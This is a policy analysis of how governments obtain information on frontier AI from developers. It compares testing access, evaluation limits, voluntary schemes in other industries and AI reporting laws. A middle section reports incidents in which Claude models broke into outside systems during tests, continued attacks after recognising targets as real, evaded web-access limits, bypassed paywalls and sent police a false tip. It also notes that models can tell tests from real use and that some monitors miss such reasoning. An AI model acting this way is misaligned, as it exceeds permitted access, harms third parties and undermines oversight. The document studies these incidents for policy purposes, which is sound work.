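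The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April the White House pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Officials objected to his connection with Anthropic, according to reports cited by The Next Web. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of the centre's parent institute was acting director. An office that needs industry expertise will often have to hire from the companies it tests, so political hostility to one company reduces the number of people the office can recruit.

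The centre is also constrained by money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Next Web put the centre's staff at fewer than 200. With close to 200 people, the budget would come to roughly $50,000 each before any spending on computing, so the centre probably has far fewer staff or draws on other funds. Five large developers could easily supply more models than such an office can examine thoroughly.

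Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an account in The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding. Both outcomes are plausible, and neither side has pointed to a finding that has changed. For foresight, the arrangement might get test results to senior decision-makers faster but make them harder for career planners to obtain or trust.

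The White House was still relying on companies to police themselves. In September, Trump asked leading AI developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. In December, six companies agreed to hire external auditors, who could partly fill that gap if they are allowed to report their findings to the government. Trump's new AI task force had also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, which would make reporting compulsory if the demand has legal force. Incident reports cover past failures, so they would add little to what officials know about the next model.

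### Coverage, timing and political relations

The arrangements differ mainly in how early officials can see a model and in who can take that access away.

| Arrangement | Models covered | When officials get access | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pledges, 2023 | Those that developers chose to submit | Before release for some, after for others | The companies and, in September 2026, the White House |
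| US agreements, 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Before and after release | The companies |
| US agreements, May 2026 | Google's, Microsoft's and xAI's as well | Before release | The companies |
| US framework, August 2026 | Those above a classified cyber threshold, under the June order | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, under the June order | The companies and the White House |

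Governments have gained access to more developers' unreleased models since 2023. In 2024 Britain could be sure of pre-release access from two developers, and by August 2026 most leading American developers had agreed to some form of American review. These arrangements still do not cover many developers elsewhere. In June, Axios reported that Chinese models held several of the top places in the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Western officials can download some of these models once they are public, but have no similar way to test them before release.

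Seeing one model 30 days early also does little for long-term planning, because it barely changes the starting point of a scenario for 2030. Repeated access could help more. Testers who saw every major model from five companies for two years could measure how fast abilities were improving and whether the companies were converging. But the government would have to keep its testing methods consistent and let its planners see the results, which is harder when directors change and tests are classified.

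Political relations affected access in almost every episode of 2026, sometimes in a company's favour. The NSA used Mythos while its parent department was trying to cut Anthropic off, apparently because the model was too useful to give up. A developer with an unusually capable model can therefore expect some access to senior officials even during a serious quarrel. A developer with an ordinary model and poor connections may have more trouble getting officials' attention, and officials may learn little about its work as a result.

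These few cases are a poor basis for estimating how much companies withhold. Journalists hear about access when someone is angry about losing it, so the cases under-represent quiet cooperation. Most of the US centre's 40 or more evaluations led to no public dispute, and some may have given officials excellent warning. Anthropic also dominates the 2026 record, and its quarrel with the Pentagon makes it an unusual company to generalise from. None of the cases shows what the same government would have learned from the same company under a legal duty to report.

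For each major model over the next few years, a government could record when the developer's staff began using it, when officials first heard of its main abilities, when they could test it, and when a foresight team received the results. It could publish the dates a year later, without naming the companies, so that outsiders could see whether delays arose inside the companies or the government.

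## What companies do not know about their own models

A record of when officials heard about each new model would still leave out the time before anyone at the company knew there was something to report, which can be months. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts of harmful things its models had done, and much of the delay in reporting these incidents came from the company not noticing them. Test results and forecasts, which matter more than incident reports to most foresight exercises, have similar gaps.

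### Why a test score is a lower bound

If a model passes a test whose answers weren't in its training data, it can do the task being tested. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right instructions, tools or settings. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the gap between the two depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

The simplest way to elicit a capability from a model is to try repeatedly. If a model can break into a certain kind of computer system in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. The chance of at least one success rises to 64 per cent after 20 independent attempts and 92 per cent after 50, and an attacker needs only one success. A company that honestly reports 20 failures in a row has ruled out less than it may seem, because a model with a success rate of 14 per cent would produce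 that result about one time in twenty.

Bengio and colleagues observe that developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training, partly by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The gains have been particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, programming and science. A company could report a model's scores accurately in March and find by June that the same model does much better with more computing power or better tools.

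Results also depend on the success rate testers require. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's time horizon for the same month, which requires success in only half of attempts, was 12 hours. That is 24 times as long, although Bengio and colleagues had probably relied on somewhat older models. A scenario team given only one of these figures would have a very different starting point from a team given only the other.

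Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so they may behave differently under test and dangerous abilities may go undetected.

Officials would learn more from a series of scores than from a single one. Suppose a company retests a model twice, each time with ten times as much computing power as before, and the model's score rises from 20 to 35 and then to 50 per cent. The model's limit is probably well above 50. If the scores were 48, 50 and 50, more computing power alone would be unlikely to change the result, though better tools still might. A company could supply such a series without revealing how it trained the model, but it would have to pay for the extra tests.

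### Incidents that nobody had noticed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic started checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the connection. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither of those two had noticed the break-in.

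The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Staff had overlooked a set of transcripts in July and found them in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review that many. The search found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

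Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, covers less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved.

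In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a Philadelphia police form, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

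| What happened | Date | When Anthropic found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 at the earliest | At least six months |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Reportedly after mid-September | Over two months |

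The last date is the least certain. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If that is right, the company told the police within about three weeks of finding out, and for most of the delay it did not know about the tip. A stricter duty to report would have shortened the delay by at most those three weeks, unless it had also made Anthropic monitor its models more closely.

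Officials had little chance of hearing about these events from anyone else, because the victims hadn't noticed them either. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search. A developer can learn where to look from another's admission, a benefit of voluntary sharing that the economic models of a single company and a single audience leave out. Anthropic in turn encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

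A developer that has never searched its transcripts will have fewer incidents to report than one that has searched hundreds of millions. Officials who compare incident counts without asking how each company searched could therefore mistake the less careful company for the safer one. Dye's model of a firm that may have no news covers part of this problem, but the firm in that model knows whether it has news, whereas Anthropic didn't know until July that there was anything to look for.

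### Candid reports that turned out to be wrong

An honest report can be less accurate when a company discloses quickly. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. By September, the company thought its models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

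The newest of the three models in the July report stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, which Anthropic cautiously took as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might behave better. Researchers later restarted the model from various points in the transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack. A foresight team that read the July report before this correction would have had an honest account of one run, but little basis for judging how the model usually behaved or whether newer models were improving.

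The original break-in rate could also be misleading. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The misbehaviour was common in a situation that rarely arose. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits, so its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The 80 per cent figure is uncertain because the simulation may not match real conditions.

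Anthropic also searched its training data but couldn't find a single cause. It did find that the tendency to misread evidence was generally weaker in newer models and that extra training on good behaviour reduced it, which gives officials some basis for expecting improvement. Knowing the cause would give them a stronger basis, because without it nobody can say with confidence which changes in training might bring the problem back.

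### Forecasts from inside and outside

Governments invite company staff to foresight exercises partly because they might see further ahead. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared the company's staff with American adults. The two groups answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 other adults took part.

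| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

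The 91 per cent is the share of responding staff who expect such a discovery to be possible, not their estimate of how likely it is.

Differences like these would greatly change a government's economic scenarios. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, median growth in American output for 2030 was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest share of this difference.

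Secret knowledge probably explains only a small part of the gap. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, which would be surprising if staff had based their answers mainly on hidden breakthroughs. Buck and Anders estimated a lead of 2.5 months, and even one several times longer would be short compared with the four years left until the end of 2030.

Experience with AI is a more plausible advantage. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly in their experience of AI's abilities, rather than in their theories of the labour market. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. Staff use AI constantly and may be better than most people at drawing out its abilities. They may also do more programming, where AI is especially useful, so the time they save could be a poor guide to its effect on nursing or retail.

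Self-selection would produce the same pattern even if staff had learned nothing at work. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 has more reason to join Anthropic than someone who expects little from AI. Staff may also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. They have less reason to exaggerate in a survey than in a meeting with investors, but owning shares could still bias what they sincerely believe.

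A government could try to separate these explanations with further surveys. If inside information matters most, staff who work with unreleased models should expect faster progress than colleagues in payroll. If self-selection matters most, new recruits should hold the company's typical views on their first day. Surveying former employees who have sold their shares could help show the effect of financial interest, although people who leave may differ in other ways from those who stay.

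Outside specialists are a better comparison than the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

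These dates don't contradict the Anthropic staff. One Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower achievement than outperforming strong professionals in every such occupation, so a person could reasonably expect the first by 2030 and the second by 2050. To find out whether insiders and outsiders disagree, someone would have to ask both groups about the same milestone.

### How the forecasts have fared

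Recent events support those who expected rapid progress. On 16 October 2026, the day Anthropic published the survey, one of Anthropic's internal models found the core of the new algorithm for 3-SAT. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or computer science, so people could argue about whether the result counts. If it does, AI reached the milestone more than four years before the survey's deadline, and most of the public had not expected that even by the deadline.

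This result supports the insiders on one question, but it doesn't show that they forecast better in general. In 2023, staff at frontier developers gave the British government forecasts of AGI arriving between 2028 and 2033, so it is too early to judge them. The September 2026 date for Sam Altman's target of an automated research intern has passed, but to judge whether the target was met, an outsider would first have to decide what an AI system must do to count as an intern. The target was also a goal rather than a forecast, and a company may set ambitious goals to motivate staff.

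The Brier score is a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. Each person gives a probability for a precisely defined event, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an insider says 90 per cent and an outsider says 40 per cent, the insider scores 0.01 and the outsider 0.36 if the event happens, and 0.81 and 0.16 if it doesn't. On a single question, the better score mostly goes to whoever leaned the right way, so a fair comparison needs dozens of questions, including some on which an optimistic forecast would be wrong.

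A foresight team could cheaply build a record of forecasting accuracy by asking company staff and outside experts the same 20 or 30 questions every year. Some questions should have deadlines within 12 months, so that officials soon learn whose judgement to trust. Staff could answer under permanent code names, which would protect them and still let the team score each person.

### What better measurement could change

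Money and effort would narrow several of these gaps. Companies could test models for longer, repeat the tests and report how scores rise with computing power. They could also catch incidents sooner. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour behind the 2026 break-ins. Separate monitors, which check a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

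After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent more false tips, but a model without internet access may perform worse than it would for a customer who allows it, so the company's scores could become less accurate.

Disclosure rules can help officials see what a company has not examined. If companies had to list the transcripts they searched as well as the tests they ran, a scenario team could treat anything not listed as an open question instead of assuming there was nothing to find.

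No rule can make a company disclose the results of an unfinished training run, or an ability that nobody has thought to look for. In August 2026, Anthropic could not have told a foresight team that its model would find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT in October. At most, it could have said what the model had already done in mathematics and how likely its researchers thought a major result was. Even with an honest probability, officials would still have needed one scenario with the breakthrough and one without it.

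## Voluntary reporting schemes in other industries

Governments have also asked companies in other industries to volunteer what they know, and official reviews record how many replied. Engineered nanomaterials are the closest parallel, because governments in the 2000s wanted to learn about a new technology from its makers before deciding how to regulate it. Schemes in aviation and cybersecurity deal mostly with things that have already gone wrong, but they have run for longer and offer legal protection to people who report. The schemes differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest why some did better but can't prove it.

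### Nanomaterials in Britain

Engineered nanomaterials are manufactured substances with particles or internal structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Familiar chemicals can behave differently at that scale, which makes them useful but may make some harmful. In 2006 Britain's environment department, Defra, had very little evidence about the risks and found it hard to tell how far existing rules covered them.

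Defra ran a voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. It asked companies and academic researchers for information on the physical and toxicological properties of their materials, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The minister responsible, Lord Rooker, said it was critical that as many organisations as possible took part.

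Few organisations submitted information to Defra's voluntary reporting scheme in the UK. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that Defra had received six submissions by April 2007, four from industry and two from academia, and believed more were on the way. A year later the total was nine, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The seventh quarterly report put it at 11 (CSEP Library, 2009). Defra's summary of its earlier consultation on the scheme counted more replies than this, 37, though some may have come from organisations with no materials to report.

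Eleven submissions could be a good or poor result, depending on how many organisations in Britain were working with nanomaterials. In May 2008, with the scheme nearly over, Defra was still arranging a telephone survey to find out more about the companies in the field. It had not published a final review by January 2009. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) had advised from the start that the scheme could supplement government-directed research into the risks but not replace it.

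### The American stewardship programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a similar programme in January 2008. It gave companies that made, imported, processed or used nanoscale materials six months to send what they already knew about properties, hazards, exposure, uses and safety practices. A second part invited them to help produce new test data. EPA contacted over 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

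According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had replied by the July deadline and 29 by December. Even if EPA had contacted all 29, fewer than one in five of those it contacted had replied. The 29 described 123 materials, and only four companies joined the testing part of the program.

Unlike Defra, EPA estimated how much it was missing. It compared the submissions with a database of nanomaterials that suppliers offered for sale and an inventory of consumer products that appeared to contain them. From these sources, it identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Companies had reported 28 of the 91, including 13 for which they reported only research versions. One chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, so the gap was wider for individual materials. EPA concluded that companies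 had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale.

The 90 per cent figure is rough. EPA counted a chemical in the suppliers' database as commercial if it appeared in at least five product forms, a threshold it chose as a starting point for discussion. The database included foreign suppliers, and the consumer inventory probably missed products whose makers didn't advertise their nanomaterials. The programme also did better on the most important materials than it did overall. Companies had reported 12 of the 14 that the OECD had chosen as a representative group for safety testing.

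The submissions were weakest on hazards. Most described physical properties, uses and safety practices, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment. Some companies probably had no such studies, and EPA concluded from the poor response to its testing programme that most were not inclined to test voluntarily. This is a useful check on economic models in which voluntary disclosure encourages testing, because they assume that a good result benefits the company, and EPA had little to offer companies for good results.

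### Why companies stayed out

In its evaluation, EPA inferred companies' motives from their actions rather than their statements. British observers had expected cost to matter. When Defra launched its scheme, edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem* suggested that organisations might be reluctant to hand over the results of expensive research they had paid for.

Companies also had reason to leave the reporting to their competitors. The law firm WilmerHale (2008) argued that the industry had a common interest in the American programme because better data would lead to more rational regulation. But a company would benefit from that regulation whether or not it had contributed data.

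Reporting could also create legal trouble. EPA identified 18 reported materials that might count as new chemicals, and companies must notify the agency before producing new chemicals commercially. Technology Law Source (2009) observed that several companies should be relieved by the report's disclaimer that its findings are not official policy. The programme helped EPA find several companies that needed to file notices or inquiries about their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. This helped regulation, but a cautious lawyer at another company could have cited it as a reason not to volunteer.

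EPA called the programme successful at its halfway point because the agency had gained considerable data that it would not otherwise have obtained within a year. The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund judged the same figures a failure in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009). The two judgements are compatible, because EPA's staff understood the technology much better than before, but a planner who relied on the submissions to describe the market would have missed most of it. EPA planned to consider compulsory reporting and testing to fill the gaps, and in 2017 it required companies to report once on their nanoscale materials.

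Australia's experience suggests that fewer companies may respond when a government repeats a voluntary request. In 2006, 22 companies answered a voluntary call for information and reported 21 types of nanomaterial. Two years later, only seven answered, and they reported six types, according to Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010). The regulator had wanted to use the 2006 answers as a baseline for measuring change, but with so few replies it could not tell whether companies had stopped using nanomaterials or just stopped reporting them. A foresight team that surveys AI companies every year could have the same problem.

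Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance a year to declare its identity, quantity and uses. The register received more than 3,000 declarations in its first year. That number isn't directly comparable with Britain's 11, because distributors file as well as makers and several companies may declare the same substance. Still, the difference is too large for counting rules alone to explain. The declarations mainly show who handles which substances. Companies don't have to run new toxicity tests, so the declarations leave out much of what EPA most wanted to know.

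### Aviation safety reports

The American Aviation Safety Reporting System began after a failure to share a warning. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to tell other airlines (NASA, 2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that people would not readily trust the agency that could punish them. So it asked NASA to act as a neutral third party, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA has run the system since 1976.

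Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report their own mistakes or hazards they have noticed. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms of the FAA's limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
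- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reporters can prove to the FAA that they filed a report without the FAA seeing it. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, removes all identifying details from its own records and destroys the original. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the reporter can produce the strip. The FAA may not ask NASA who took part in an incident, and NASA may not reveal it.

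The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had collected more than two million reports, and NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. In a typical case from 2023, an alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait. The agency promised to correct the charts.

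Voluntary schemes can receive more reports than they can process. An older article by the news organisation InvestigateWest found that NASA fully processed only about 20 per cent of reports, because funding had not risen since 1997 while the number of reports rose sharply. Staff read every report, but most never reached the public database.

The reports also can't show how common a problem is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns readers against treating them as a statistically valid sample. Reporting is voluntary, and someone who fears that the FAA will hear about a mistake has more to gain from reporting it than someone whose mistake went unnoticed. People who break a rule deliberately get no immunity, so they have less reason to report. Annual totals can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. They fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when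 the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government and one another. It protects companies that follow its procedures from legal liability, including under antitrust law. The government's main channel is a free automated system that passes these signs between members. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, concluded that the law had helped, since companies previously had no readily available way to share such information.

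*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives a less encouraging account of participation.

| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators and defences shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
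| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared depended mostly on the decisions of single members. The Record reported that it collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because one private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied more than four-fifths of the indicators in each of the two main collections. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024, but on this system the improvement depended heavily on that platform. The inspector general partly blamed inadequate recruitment for the fall in membership. Legal protection evidently did not keep members in the system, although the 10 who answered the inspector general's questions, out of 135 asked,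 found it useful.

Legal protection for sharing cyber threat information has been uncertain since the 2015 law expired at the end of September 2025, because Congress has revived it only through short extensions. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the law until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that organisations already sharing information can continue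 when legal protection is uncertain, while new ones need more reassurance.

Major cyberattacks, including those on SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline, persuaded Congress that voluntary cooperation did not give the government a clear enough picture, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

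More than four years later, the duty to report is still not in force. The responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and many commenters on the draft had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House received the final version on 1 October 2026 and was still reviewing it in November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to the agency, and companies do so voluntarily. How much more the government will learn under the 2022 law is not yet known. But a government that makes reporting mandatory after voluntary sharing falls short should expect to rely on voluntary reports for several more years.

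### Comparing the schemes with frontier AI

| | Legal protection | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains | Can officials detect silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials (US programme) | Confidentiality, but no exemption from existing duties | The regulator | Some influence on future rules | Partly, from product lists |
| Aviation | Limited immunity from penalties | A neutral agency | Protection from a fine or suspension | Sometimes, if someone else noticed the event |
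| Cybersecurity (2015 law) | Protection from liability, including under antitrust law | A government agency and other members | Warnings from other members | Rarely, since victims can hide attacks |
| Frontier AI (voluntary arrangements) | Little so far | Testing bodies and security agencies, some close to officials who can restrict a model | Expert help, goodwill and some influence on rules | Easily for a whole company, rarely for a single capability |

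Frontier AI most resembles nanomaterials in what a company gains by reporting and in how little legal protection it gets. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers. EPA had to find and persuade hundreds of nanomaterials companies, while a government can contact every frontier developer directly and will notice if one doesn't respond. By August 2026 most leading American developers had also accepted some form of government review, so the low participation in EPA's scheme in 2008 is a poor guide to whether AI companies will join.

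EPA's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials may be a better guide to what AI companies will share once they join a foresight exercise than to whether they will join. Nanomaterials companies readily described their products' uses but sent few toxicity studies. The audit of White House commitments found that AI companies similarly reported more on capabilities than on safety. EPA could check companies' catalogues for unreported materials, because companies have to advertise what they sell. AI companies do not need to advertise models that only their own staff use, so catalogues would not reveal unreported internal models, which are the most important omission for foresight.

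A scheme with few members can also lose much of its information when one leaves. When one member left the cybersecurity system, the government lost nearly all the indicators in its federal collection. If one of five frontier developers stopped talking to a foresight team, the team might lose its only source of information on the most capable models.

Anonymity is hard to copy for the same reason. It is hard to identify a pilot from one report among 106,087 in a year, especially once NASA has removed the names. A report that an unreleased model had found a new kind of algorithm would point to one of a handful of companies, and a specialist could probably guess which. Destroying the original would also prevent officials from checking a company's forecasts against later events, which a foresight team needs to do but an aviation analyst mostly doesn't.

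The secrets differ even more in commercial value. A pilot's account of a wrong turn is worth nothing to a rival airline, and a company that warns others about an attack can still use the warning itself. A new training method may be the main reason an AI developer is ahead, and immunity from lawsuits would not make up for losing that lead. But such secrets can lose value quickly once competitors catch up or the company releases the model. A team planning for 2030 could therefore ask for details six months late, when sharing them would harm the company less. This delay would not help officials preparing for next month's release.

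Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA might well discover a violation and could otherwise penalize them for it. A company that discovers an impressive ability in its model has usually broken no rule, so the government has no penalty to waive, but the company may fear new restrictions. The aviation system's separation of NASA, which receives the reports, from the FAA, which can impose penalties, is more useful for addressing that fear. A government could similarly let a body with no power over AI companies receive their reports and pass on only general findings. The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models shows why companies might value that separation, but there are so few developers that even a general finding could reveal its source.

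The aviation model fits individual employees better than companies. Frontier developers have thousands of staff between them, so a researcher's report about a model that got round its restrictions during a test would be harder to trace to a person than to a company. Staff also see near misses that never reach the company's own incident reports. But unlike pilots, many of them have signed confidentiality agreements, and the FAA's immunity works only because the FAA itself would have imposed the penalty. An AI researcher mainly risks being sued or dismissed by an employer, and a government can limit that risk only by changing the law.

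## What compulsory reporting adds for AI, and what it misses

A legal duty to report removes a company's freedom to stay silent, but only on the subjects the law covers. The AI reporting laws of December 2026 mostly cover risks and accidents, which are only part of what a foresight team needs to know. The American duty that most directly required companies to report their plans lasted less than 15 months.

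### What the laws require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies also had to report how they protected these models and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

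These duties covered much of Belfield's list of facts to share before training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No public account of what companies filed seems to exist, so there is little evidence of how well the duties worked.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or when they learn that it will. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the Act's safety duties. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, but the duties still apply to every developer that puts such a model on the European market.

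California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while deadlines in California and under the EU code depend on severity.

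| Law | Plans and computing power | Capabilities and internal use | Incidents | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to January 2025 | Planned training runs; location and power of large clusters | Red-team results | No duty | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice of large models; computation and energy used in training | Test results and risk assessments for models entering the market | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
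| California's SB 53 | No direct duty | A public report at release; summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | Critical incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The public; the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

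None of these laws gives foresight teams a right to see the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them through a confidential portal, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary for the Legislature and the Governor. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Planners will therefore get a count of incidents and some general lessons, but probably not the details that would change a scenario.

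The restrictions are tighter for internal models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise state laws that limit how officials can share companies' assessments of internal use. Such an assessment might describe a surprising advance in automated AI research that federal officials would want to know about, but it could stay "locked away in a state agency in Illinois." The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed an agreement to protect it.

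### The hack that did not count

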